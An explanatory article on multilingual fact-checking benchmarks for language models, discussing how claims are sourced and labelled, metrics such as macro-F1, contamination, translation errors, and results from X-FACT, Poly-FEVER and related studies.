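# Multilingual fact-checking benchmarks for large language models

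## What a multilingual fact-checking benchmark measures

A multilingual fact-checking benchmark is a set of claims in several languages, each with a known verdict, that researchers use to measure how well a language model tells true claims from false ones. A claim is a statement that someone can check against evidence. Its verdict, or label, is a rating such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence". Giving a claim its correct verdict is called claim verification.

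Most of the claims in these benchmarks come from professional fact-checkers. In its yearly count, the Duke Reporters' Lab found 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026). Their output is small compared with what circulates online. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. This gap explains the interest in whether language models could do some of the work, and in which languages.

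Suppose a model gets 80% of a benchmark's English claims right and 60% of its Bengali ones. The model may be worse at Bengali, but the two sets of claims can also differ in many ways besides language. The gap shows that the model is worse at Bengali only if the benchmark controls for those other differences.

### From a claim online to a scored answer

In March 2018 the German outlet Freie Welt claimed that Muslim prayers were compulsory at a Catholic school. A week later the fact-checking newsroom Correctiv published an article rating the claim "größtenteils falsch" (mostly false). The article's web address alone reveals the finding that pupils at the school do not have to pray along.

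Many fact-checkers add a short piece of code to their articles so that software can recognise them. The code follows ClaimReview, a standard format developed in 2015. Google stopped highlighting ClaimReview results in its search pages in 2025, but the format is open and anyone can still use it (Poynter, 2025). ClaimReview records are also the main source of data for benchmark builders. For *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) collected about 398,000 of them from 2016 to 2026.

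Google's guide for web publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, lists the fields of a ClaimReview record. The table matches these fields with the entry for the German claim in X-FACT, a benchmark that Gupta and Srikumar (2021) built from fact-checks in 25 languages.

| Part of the fact-check | ClaimReview field | Benchmark entry |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | claimReviewed | "Muslimische Gebete sind Pflichtprogramm an katholischer Schule." |
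| Who made it | author (under itemReviewed) | Freie Welt |
| When | datePublished (under itemReviewed) | 16 March 2018 |
| Who checked it | author | de.correctiv.org |
| The verdict | alternateName (under reviewRating) | Mostly-False |

Turning fact-checking records into benchmark data takes some judgement. The claim text in the records is often unusable as it stands. Rothermel and colleagues found incomplete sentences, texts that give away the verdict, and texts that open with padding such as "Social media posts claiming", so they had language models rewrite the claims. The verdicts also need to be standardised, because every fact-checking organisation has its own rating scale. Google warns that the scales can differ subtly, especially in the intermediate ratings. Gupta and Srikumar translated all the ratings into English and then, with advice from the Indian fact-checker Factly, mapped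 them by hand onto seven labels.

Other compilers map verdicts to labels differently. CIMPLE Explorer, a browser for another database of fact-checks, lists the same Correctiv article and the same German sentence with the label "not verifiable". A model that answers "mostly false" would therefore be right by one collection and wrong by the other. This single case doesn't show how common such conflicts are, but it shows that the "known verdict" depends partly on who compiled the data.

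The last step is the test itself. The researcher sends the model the claim with a list of permitted verdicts, and a program compares the reply with the label. Suppose the model answers "false". Under exact matching that is an error, and exactly as bad an error as "true" would have been. Rothermel and colleagues avoid this by placing verdicts on a scale from −1 to 1 and squaring the distance between the model's score and the reference score. If the reference were −2/3, an answer of −1 would cost 1/9 and an answer of +1 would cost 25/9, twenty-five times as much. (A reply that gives no definite verdict needs a scoring rule of its own.)

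### Accuracy and macro-F1

Most benchmarks use labels and exact matching, then summarize the results in one of two ways. One is accuracy, the share of claims that the model gets right. Accuracy can be misleading when most claims have the same verdict. If 90 of 100 claims are false, a model that always answers "false" is 90% accurate, even though it can't tell true claims from false ones.

Macro-F1 is harder to fool. For each verdict it combines two quantities: precision, the share of the model's answers with that verdict that are correct, and recall, the share of the claims with that verdict that the model finds. The F1 score for a verdict is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all verdicts, so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the example, "false" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives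 an F1 of about 0.95. "True" has an F1 of zero, because the model never finds a true claim. The average is about 0.47. (Some papers multiply the figure by 100.)

Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect, and Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview records yield a claim that is acceptable as presented. In their review *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) list accuracy and F1 among the usual measures and warn that they can mislead when labels are unevenly distributed. The two measures can also differ widely. When Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested several models on X-FACT for *When Scale Meets Diversity*, one version of Qwen 2.5 scored 39.5 out of 100 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each claim has one label, and 15.9 on macro-F1.

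Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of verdicts. If only half the claims in a second language are false, the always-"false" model's accuracy there is 50%, down from 90% in the first, and its macro-F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.33. This gap comes entirely from the choice of claims. Macro-F1 also depends on the number of labels. If the ten remaining claims in the first example were spread over six other verdicts, the same answers would earn a macro-F1 of about 0.14. Macro-F1 scores from a two-label benchmark and a seven-label benchmark are therefore not directly comparable, even in the same language.

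### What the model has to work with

Researchers run these tests under three conditions, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

In a closed-book test, the model sees only the claim, perhaps with its date or the claimant's name. The test measures what the model learned in training, plus its use of any clues in the claim's wording. Those clues can raise scores considerably. Gupta and Srikumar trained a classifier on the text of the claims alone, and on familiar languages and sources it did far better than always choosing the most common verdict. They concluded that it had partly learned spurious patterns. General-purpose chatbots are not trained in this way on a benchmark's own claims, and their closed-book results can be poor. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early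 2025 on more than 6,000 claims about US politics from PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-point scale. Standard models without search reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

A gold-evidence test gives the model evidence that the benchmark treats as correct and sufficient. The model does not have to recall or find anything, only judge whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For the German claim, the evidence might be a statement from the school about who has to attend the prayers.

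Supplying evidence does not always test how well a model reasons from it. DeVerna and colleagues also gave their models summaries of PolitiFact articles, and macro-F1 rose as high as 0.90. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the matching summary among the three, six or nine it was given and copy the verdict. That skill is useful in a product, but measuring it is a weak test of reasoning from evidence.

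A benchmark's evidence can also be too limited to settle a claim. X-FACT supplies snippets from search results, but when Gupta and Srikumar examined 100 Hindi examples, only 45% of the snippets were sufficient. This may partly explain why evidence helped unevenly in tests by Shcharbakova and colleagues. Adding evidence raised Mistral Nemo's macro-F1 from 8.5 to 14.8 when the prompt included a few examples, but lowered the score of Qwen 2.5, which had been fine-tuned on the task, from 16.9 to 15.9.

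In a search-enabled test, the model may look for evidence on the web. This comes closest to a fact-checker's job, but the model must write a query, choose among the results, read them, and reach a verdict, so a low score could come from a failure at any of these steps. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) therefore tests separately whether a model can connect a claim with the relevant fact-check, judge the claim from that article, and retrieve context by itself.

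The results of search-enabled tests also depend on which pages the search can return. DeVerna and colleagues left the search tools on their default settings, so models could often look up PolitiFact's own published verdict, though the gains from search were still moderate. Rothermel and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding every page that appeared after the claim, which leaves the model with roughly the evidence the first fact-checker had. On claims from early 2026, search cut the mean squared error of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.453 to 0.183, where lower is better and always answering "not enough information" scores about 1. Search made almost no difference for the older GPT-4o, which scored 0.826 without it and 0.841 with it.

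Dates matter in closed-book tests for a similar reason. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains nothing. Contamination means that the training data included a claim's verdict, or enough evidence to settle it. The Correctiv article has been public since March 2018, so it may well be in a recent model's training data, and a correct answer may be recall. Such an answer is fair if the test is meant to measure recall, but it is a poor guide to how the model would handle a new claim. Contamination can also distort comparisons between languages, since the claims in one language may be older than those in another, or their fact-checks more widely copied. Claims from after the cutoff avoid most of the problem, which is why VeriTaS adds new ones every quarter.

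### Native claims and parallel claims

A benchmark is multilingual if it contains claims in several languages. Cross-lingual ability is a narrower concept, referring to how well a model can use what it knows or finds in one language when working in another. The source of the claims mostly determines whether a multilingual benchmark measures this ability.

In the native design, each language has its own claims, usually taken from fact-checkers who work in that language. X-FACT (31,189 claims) and the dataset behind *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (61,500 claims in 30 languages) use this design. Its main advantage is that people made these claims, in those words, about their own schools and politicians, but almost everything else changes along with the language.

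Another entry in X-FACT is a statement by the Brazilian politician Henrique Meirelles that social security takes up 57% of the budget. The Brazilian fact-checkers called it exaggerated, and the benchmark labels it partly true. If a model gets this claim right and the German one wrong, its Portuguese may be better than its German, but the difference could also have other causes. The Brazilian claim concerns a national budget and the German one a single school, so the model may have seen more material about the first in training. A search would probably turn up official figures for the budget but only a handful of local reports on the school. The verdicts also differ, so a model that leans towards "partly true" would get the Brazilian claim right because of that bias. The claims may also differ in difficulty regardless of language.

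Averaging over thousands of claims removes such differences only if they are unrelated to language, and there is reason to doubt that. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of whether a claim's language affects a model's fact-checking, drew on a collection that covered 78 languages and 454 fact-checking organisations, but eight publishers accounted for 73% of it. In such a collection, a language's score may largely reflect which claims one or two newsrooms choose to check and how strictly they rate them.

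The parallel design uses the same claims in every language, usually by translating them, so the region, verdict, date and difficulty of the underlying question are identical across languages. If a model rejects a claim in English but accepts it in Bengali, either its knowledge did not transfer between the languages or the translation is wrong. In a search-enabled test, the cause could also be that the web has less relevant information in Bengali.

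Parallel claims measure cross-lingual ability much better than non-parallel ones. *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions from native sources in 11 language groups, criticizes translated benchmarks because they "inadvertently reward cross-lingual transfer". A model can do well in a language by drawing on facts it learned in English. This is a flaw in a test of local knowledge, but it is the very ability that a test of transfer is meant to measure. A stronger objection, raised in *Macaron* (2026), is that translated sets allow controlled comparison but inherit the framing and assumptions of their source. For example, a Bengali test made from American claims shows how a model handles American controversies in Bengali.

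*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compares how 29 models rank on translated and native general knowledge tests. The translated tests were machine translations of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice exam, and the native tests were in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau reached 0.89 where the native test covered ordinary school subjects. It was 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden, which means that roughly one pair of models in four ranked in the opposite order.

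Strong models tend to do well on every test, so translated and native scores should agree somewhat whatever the tests contain. Thellmann and colleagues therefore also checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after controlling for model size and general proficiency in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons and marginally in two, but not for the test of Swedish facts. That was also the only test with open-ended answers, so its format may partly explain the result. None of these tests uses fact-checkers' claims, but a rumour about a particular German school looks more like the Swedish facts than like school chemistry, so translated claims would probably be no better a substitute for native ones than the translated test was for the Swedish one.

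Some benchmarks for factual questions combine the two designs. *MultiLoKo* (2025) has locally sourced questions in 31 languages, with translations from each language into English and from English into the others. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) has questions about different countries in parallel versions across languages, so a question's language can vary independently of the region it concerns.

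## X-FACT (2021): fact-checkers' claims in 25 languages

Before X-FACT, the few multilingual collections of checked claims were small or dealt only with COVID-19. Gupta and Srikumar wanted a larger one on general topics, and they left out English because other datasets already covered it. They found fact-checkers through the directories of the International Fact-Checking Network and the Duke Reporters' Lab, then downloaded each site's articles. They skipped sites from which software could not extract a clear claim and rating. These included the news agency AFP, partly because its ratings are often whole sentences.

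That left 85 sites. Gupta and Srikumar then removed 54 where a single label made up more than 80% of the verdicts, because models train badly on such unbalanced data. Removing them means X-FACT underrepresents newsrooms that rate nearly everything false. Sites with fewer than 60 claims were also removed. The final list has 32 websites, and 19 of the 25 languages have just one. All the French claims come from Africa Check, and all the Russian ones from a fact-checker in Kazakhstan.

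Five of the seven labels form a scale: true, mostly true, partly true, mostly false and false. The sixth is for claims hard to categorise, for instance because evidence is lacking, and the seventh is "other". In the training data, 39% of the claims are false, 23% partly true and 21% true. The other four labels together make up about 16%.

Gupta and Srikumar collected evidence by searching Google for each claim and keeping the snippets (the few lines of text under each link) from the top five results. They did not use the full pages because their model could process only 512 tokens, or word pieces, at a time. In the Hindi sample, only 45% of the snippets were sufficient, while full pages would have been enough for 83% of the claims. Each entry also has metadata, such as the claimant and the website. The website's name is a useful clue because a model can learn which verdicts a newsroom tends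 to give.

### What the three test splits measure

X-FACT has 19,079 training claims in 13 languages, 2,535 claims for tuning, and three test sets. The in-domain test (3,826 claims) uses new claims from the same languages and fact-checkers as the training data. The out-of-domain test (2,368 claims) uses languages from the training data but takes its claims from other fact-checkers. It measures whether a model can judge claims in, say, Turkish, or has only learned the habits of one Turkish fact-checker. For the zero-shot test (3,381 claims in 12 languages), Gupta and Srikumar used languages and fact-checkers that do not appear in the training data.

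A drop from in-domain to zero-shot therefore mixes the effect of a new language with that of a new newsroom. Comparing the out-of-domain and zero-shot scores doesn't cleanly separate the two, because the sets also differ in their labels. According to the label counts in *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the out-of-domain set has no "mostly true" or "mostly false" claims, while 12% of the zero-shot claims are mostly false. Always answering "false" earned a macro-F1 of 6.9 out of 100 in-domain and 10.6 out-of-domain, mainly because the out-of-domain score is averaged over fewer labels.

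The three splits also measure transfer only for models trained on X-FACT, so for a chatbot given only a prompt, they are just different sets of claims.

In 2021 Gupta and Srikumar trained mBERT, a multilingual model that Google released in 2018. Their best version, which used evidence and metadata, reached a macro-F1 of 41.9 in-domain, which they give as "around 40%" in their abstract. No version scored above 17 on the other two tests. The evidence snippets contributed little. Without metadata, the model scored 38.9 with the real snippets and 37.5 with random ones in the same language. Adding 12,311 English claims from PolitiFact to the training data lowered the best score to 38.0, possibly because those claims were mostly political.

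Early progress on the zero-shot test was slow. *CONCRETE* (Huang, Zhai and Ji, 2022) gained 2.23 points by retrieving evidence from several languages. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* extended existing claim collections to 2024, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) includes all 25 X-FACT languages in its tests.

### Small trained models against larger general ones

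In July 2025, Shcharbakova and colleagues compared two small models with three larger ones on X-FACT. The small models were XLM-R, with 270 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and mT5, with 580 million. XLM-R is an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers. An added layer uses these numbers to pick one of the seven labels. The larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, generate text, so they write out the label.

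The researchers trained the small models on claims with evidence. With XLM-R, they also tried training only the added layer. They tested the larger models with a prompt containing seven worked examples, one per label, and separately with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the claim alone and the second for the claim with evidence.

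| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fully trained | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| XLM-R, added layer only | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| mT5, fully trained | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 11.4 / 12.7 | 11.2 / 13.0 | 12.9 / 10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 16.9 / 15.9 | 11.1 / 15.1 | 11.7 / 15.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, prompted | 8.5 / 14.8 | 9.7 / 16.1 | 10.6 / 15.1 |
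| Mistral Nemo, LoRA | 10.3 / 14.6 | 9.6 / 12.1 | 8.2 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 10.8 / 14.0 | 8.7 / 13.3 | 8.7 / 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 15.5 / 14.3 | 13.5 / 11.2 | 12.1 / 9.6 |

XLM-R beat the 2021 record by 15.8 points and the best of the larger models by 40.8. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that small specialised models may suit this task better. They also report that the larger models have trouble using evidence and are biased towards frequent labels.

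The models' trouble with evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. Evidence raised the score in 13 of the 18 comparisons in the table, including all six for Mistral Nemo. The clear exception is the fine-tuned Llama, which did worse with evidence on every test. Shcharbakova and colleagues propose that generative models are at a disadvantage because they process text from left to right, whereas an encoder can relate every part of the claim to every part of the evidence. But they concede that the differences are too small to show that these models can't use evidence. *AfrIFact* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found small or inconsistent gains from evidence.

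The case for a bias towards frequent labels is based on the gap between macro-F1 and accuracy. Fine-tuned Qwen with evidence had an accuracy of 39.5% in-domain and 47.1% out-of-domain. Always answering "false" would have scored 38.3% and 46.8%, so Qwen may have been doing something close to that. The other setups are harder to explain this way, because all of them were less accurate than always answering "false" on all three tests. The paper has no breakdown by label, so it is unclear which labels these models preferred.

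### Answers in the wrong language

The scores were low partly because the models did not always return a valid label. The prompt was in English and asked for an English label. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, a companion study by Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, counted how often the fine-tuned models failed to give one. Qwen almost always gave a valid label, with 2 invalid replies in-domain and 13 in the zero-shot test. Llama failed on about 6% of the claims and Mistral Nemo on 20%. Most of the invalid replies were in the language of the claim, and some were empty.

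The failures behind these averages were concentrated in certain languages. Mistral Nemo answered 72% of the Tamil claims in Tamil, 57% of the Bengali ones in Bengali and 55% of the Arabic ones in Arabic. Llama gave no valid label for 46% of the Georgian claims. The scoring program looked only for English labels, so a correct verdict in Bengali counted as a failure. For these two models, a low Bengali score partly reflects whether the model switches to English when told to. A researcher could separate this from fact-checking ability by accepting labels in any language, or by having the model choose a number.

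Formatting errors can't fully explain the low scores, since Qwen gave valid labels and still scored below 13 in Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi. Its best scores were 34 in Norwegian and about 31 in Polish and Indonesian. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that the writing system matters, because languages in Latin script did better overall. They also consider the developer's official support for a language a better predictor of performance than the amount of data available in it. Both explanations are uncertain, because Qwen officially supports Bengali but not Norwegian, and the Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi claims all come from editions of a single fact-checker, Newschecker. Its choice of claims and its ratings could account for some of the apparent effect of script.

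### How much of the gap is due to the setup?

The small and large models were not compared on equal terms. Shcharbakova and colleagues trained all of XLM-R's parameters, but only a small added set for the larger models, which they also ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory. They note that XLM-R reached 51.4 even when they trained only its added layer. That is a fair point about the amount of training, but it doesn't rule out other problems in how they trained or ran the larger models.

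There probably were such problems. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA in 2026 and gave it the same Google snippets, it scored 40 in-domain, 26 out-of-domain and 22 in the zero-shot test, compared with 14.3, 11.2 and 9.6 earlier. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 46 in-domain. One possible cause of the earlier low scores is the training data. In the companion study, the researchers balanced it across languages and labels, which must have meant discarding many claims, since X-FACT has 5,601 training claims in Portuguese and only 624 in Serbian. If they did the same in the main study, the larger models learned from much less data than X-FACT offers.

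On the same snippets, XLM-R's in-domain lead shrinks from about 41 points to about 12. Its lead on the out-of-domain and zero-shot tests remains large, but those scores are odd. mBERT, mT5 and the models that Kumar and colleagues trained all lost a third or more of their in-domain score when the fact-checkers changed, while the fully trained XLM-R lost less than a fifth. XLM-R's scores of 47.6 out-of-domain and 43.2 zero-shot are also very close to the plain accuracy of always answering "false", which is 46.8% and 43.5% on those tests. This may be a coincidence, but the paper reports both metrics only for the larger models, so researchers should repeat the XLM-R test before relying heavily on it.

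Kumar and colleagues also replaced the snippets with passages from the full web pages. Llama then reached 67 in-domain, well above XLM-R, and 41 and 30 on the other tests. This fits the 2021 estimate that full pages would settle many more claims. However, the pages can include the fact-check itself. In the paper's worked example, the claim is a Hindi rumour about a police inspector, and the evidence is an article calling it untrue by Aaj Tak, one of X-FACT's two Hindi fact-checkers. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding a published verdict rather than weighing evidence. Snippets can have the same problem. One of the seven examples in the prompt by Shcharbakova and colleagues includes a snippet that quotes the claim and invites readers to see the check.

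Models with 7 to 12 billion parameters are large compared with XLM-R but not with many other LLMs, and results for them may not carry over to bigger models. In *AfrIFact*, most models averaged around 33% accuracy on African languages when prompted without examples, but Gemma 3 27B came close to 60%. *M4FC* (2025), a benchmark of claims with images, found that proprietary models did about as well on multilingual claims as on English ones, while many open-weight models varied much more. X-FACT's 2025 results show that a trained small model can beat a mid-sized general one when computing resources are limited, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models.

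### A company's test against stronger models

*Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) included stronger models. Both authors work for Factiverse, a Norwegian company whose product includes the paper's small models. The company has published its test data but not its training data. *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models* (Setty, 2024) had already reported that small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4.

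The paper covers two tasks that differ from X-FACT's. Claim detection means deciding whether a sentence is worth checking. Stance classification means deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is mixed. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100, and its last column gives the cost of claim detection.

| Model | Detection, 114 languages | Detection, English | Stance, 28 languages | Stance, English | Cost per 1,000 claims |
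|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's models | 72.8 | 90.5 | 62.1 | 80.4 | $0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 61.2 | 60.5 | $4.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 67.1 | $0.25 |
| Qwen3-8b | 47.4 | 36.5 | 60.2 | 61.6 | $0.03 |

Amatya and Setty conclude that compact fine-tuned models still beat prompted language models, but their averages don't support this. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 leads in claim detection and GPT-5.2 in stance, although the stance differences are within the margin of error. Factiverse's models do come first in claim detection by micro-F1, and they are far ahead in English.

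The English lead is somewhat suspect because Factiverse's detection model was trained on the company's own labels. The general models got a short prompt that defined a check-worthy statement as one that a search engine could verify. Two months later, *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) tested the company's detection model on two public English datasets and gave the general models detailed criteria and six examples. On sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates, GPT-5.2 scored 84.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.2, against 78.9 for the company's model (weighted F1, in which common labels count for more). On the other dataset, the general models led by 8 to 10 points. *MultiCW* (2026) found the opposite in 16 languages, with small trained models consistently beating 15 general ones, but it gave the general models no examples.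 A small model's lead in claim detection seems to depend a good deal on how well the prompt explains what the labels mean.

Claim detection scores are hard to compare between languages because Amatya and Setty machine-translated English sentences into the other languages, so some low scores may reflect bad translations. They report that GPT-5.2 fell from 85 in English to 42 in Nepali, while their own model stayed between 65 and 85. But their results table gives English scores of 61.8 and 90.5 for the same two models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In stance classification, GPT-5.2 and Claude were well ahead in Amharic, Akan and Hindi, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small trained models are the safer choice for low-resource languages.

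The advantage in speed and cost is much better established. Factiverse's detection model takes 1.3 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 0.4 seconds for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, and a newsroom can run it on its own machines without sending confidential material to another company. For an organisation that scans every sentence of every debate, these advantages could easily outweigh two points of macro-F1.

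## Poly-FEVER (2025): the same claims translated into 11 languages

In X-FACT, claims in different languages usually come from different newsrooms, so a performance gap between two languages has several possible causes. *Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Anjum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by translating one set of English claims into Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Tamil, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. Each of its 77,973 claims appears in all 11 languages with the same verdict. Results are comparable across languages only if the translations preserve the meaning of the claims.

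Most of the claims come from FEVER, an English dataset of 185,445 claims. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators alter sentences from Wikipedia, for example by rephrasing or negating them. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". One claim in *FEVER DATA*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is "Gabrielle Union was in a movie." The evidence is a sentence naming three of her films, so the verdict is clear, although the claim is too trivial for a fact-checker to investigate.

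Zhang and colleagues added climate claims from the Climate-FEVER dataset and biomedical claims from SciFact. They dropped all the "not enough info" claims, so random guessing would get about half the answers right, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify claims that can't be settled.

### Translation for $2,644

The researchers considered Google Cloud Translation, DeepL and language models. Multilingual co-authors reviewed selected claims in two languages and found Google's translations the most accurate. DeepL made structural errors, such as turning "The book was read by him" into "Book by him read". The researchers ruled out language models because they might add invented details. Google charged $2,644 to translate more than 80,000 claims into ten languages, or about a third of a cent per translation.

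Other translation tools may suit some languages better than Google's. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) preferred DeepL for translating FEVER's claims into Czech in *CsFEVER and CTKFacts*, because it coped better with words that have several meanings and with film titles, which are very common in FEVER.

To check the quality of the translations, Zhang and colleagues had 5% of the benchmark rated with GEMBA, a method in which a language model compares a translation with its source. The usual prompt, reproduced in *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), asks for a score between 0 ("no meaning preserved") and 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). These were the averages:

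| Language | GEMBA score |
|---|---|
| Korean | 93.0 |
| Hindi | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 91.8 |
| Japanese | 91.5 |
| Chinese | 91.3 |
| Thai | 91.1 |
| Arabic | 90.8 |
| Georgian | 90.8 |
| Tamil | 90.0 |
| Amharic | 88.9 |

The scores are high and close together, which is somewhat reassuring. But an average of 91 could mean that most translations are slightly clumsy, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. Only the second case would do much harm to a fact-checking benchmark.

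It is also unclear how well GEMBA works for these languages. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, validated it for English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English, and only for comparing whole translation systems. Poly-FEVER uses none of these pairs. A model that reads Amharic poorly may also judge Amharic translations poorly. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested GEMBA on translations from Pali and found it the best automatic signal of major errors. However, its performance depended on how strong the scoring model was, and people still had to review the translations.

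### How translation errors affect the scores

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that translation errors can produce much of an apparent gap in model performance between languages. The researchers examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. The German version of one problem omitted a "not", so it asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not. On the original test, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About 10 points of the difference came from a scoring program that misread French number formats. After the researchers fixed both the program and the questions, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

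Weaker models still had part of their language gap on the corrected test. Gemma 3 12B scored 12 points lower in Swahili than in English. Most of the models in Poly-FEVER are older and weaker than Gemma 3 12B, so translation probably doesn't explain all of their language gaps.

A lost "not" is even worse in a true-or-false benchmark, because it reverses the verdict while the label stays the same. As a rough guide to how often translation spoils a claim, Ullrich and colleagues found that inadequate translation had invalidated 5% of a sample of 1,257 Czech claims with their evidence. If translation reversed the meaning of 5% of the claims in some language, a model that would get 80% right with sound translations would score 77%, since it would be marked right on only a fifth of the reversed claims. Errors at this rate could account for a gap of a few points, but not one of twenty.

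A smaller shift in meaning occurred in an earlier translation of FEVER. *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) used DeepL to translate claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. One English evidence sentence says that Roman Atwood is best known for his vlogs (video diaries), but the Japanese and Chinese translations say "blogs". If this sentence were a claim in Poly-FEVER, it would be labelled "true" in every language, so a model that correctly rejected the Chinese version would be marked wrong.

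Chang and colleagues also had professional translators redo 600 examples. On average, models scored within 0.7 points of their results on the machine translations. This is good evidence that machine translation can work, but the finding may not carry over to Poly-FEVER. None of XFEVER's five languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic, which Poly-FEVER includes. XFEVER also supplies evidence translated by the same software, so a mistake that appears in both the claim and the evidence may not change the model's verdict. This can't happen in Poly-FEVER's closed-book tests, which supply no evidence.

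Even a correct translation can change how hard a claim is to check. When translating "Simon Pegg is an actor" into Japanese, DeepL spelled the name in Japanese characters, while the professional translator left it in Latin letters. The version with Latin letters is probably easier for a model whose training data covers Pegg mainly in English.

### Results by language

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and the newer LLaMA-3.1 8B. Long prompts confused the models in early trials, so the researchers shortened the instruction to little more than a request for "true" or "false". They wrote two kinds of prompt and translated each into all 11 languages. Because the instruction changes language along with the claim, a low score in Tamil may partly mean that the model misunderstood what to do. The X-FACT tests showed how large such effects can be. Isolating them would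 require testing the same claim with the instruction in different languages.

LLaMA-3.1 8B was less accurate in English than in seven of the other ten languages, which contradicts the paper's discussion. This result is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Meta officially supports only two of those ten languages for this model, Hindi and Thai, so the model is unlikely to contain more knowledge in most of the seven than in English.

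A possible explanation is that the model is biased towards one answer, and that this bias varies by language. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their claims are true. In FEVER's training data, 73% of the claims with a definite verdict are true. If Poly-FEVER has the same mix, a model that always answered "true" in Georgian and always "false" in English would score 73% in Georgian and 27% in English, regardless of what the claims said. Using the same claims in every language doesn't remove this problem, but reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims would reveal it.

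All ten translated languages also use non-Latin scripts. A gap between English and the rest could come from the script, the amount of training data or both, and Poly-FEVER has no other Latin-script language, such as Spanish or Swahili, to help separate them. XFEVER has both kinds of script, and its results are mixed. After training on English examples only, mBERT scored 87.9% in English, 82.6% in Indonesian, 82.1% in Chinese and 72.4% in Japanese. Adding machine-translated training examples raised the Japanese score to 85.4% on the same test. Most of the Japanese gap therefore came from the model and its training, unless mBERT had only learned the quirks of DeepL's Japanese translations.

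### Topics, web pages and retrieval

Zhang and colleagues looked for explanations in the topics of the claims and in the material available on the web. To sort the claims by topic, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and treats each claim as a mixture of these groups. They chose 22 topics because this number gave the most coherent groups. Since the mix of topics is the same in every language, researchers can check whether a model's weakness in Bengali is general or limited to, say, music.

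Poly-FEVER also used automated web searches to measure how unevenly web material is spread across the languages. It concludes that both the topic and the availability of web resources affect how often models make errors. This is plausible, but the evidence for web resources is weak because languages with few web pages usually also have less training data and worse machine translation, and any of these could lower the scores.

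In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the model was less accurate in all 11 languages when they gave it retrieved evidence than when they gave it only the claim's topic. The search probably returned passages that didn't settle the claims, or the model used them badly. A shortage of pages in Amharic or Georgian can't explain the drop, because it also occurred in English.

Models can learn to use evidence better. *AfrIFact* fine-tuned AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, on examples with and without evidence. The fine-tuned model averaged 60% on health claims in those languages with evidence and 47% without it.

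### Old claims and "hallucination detection"

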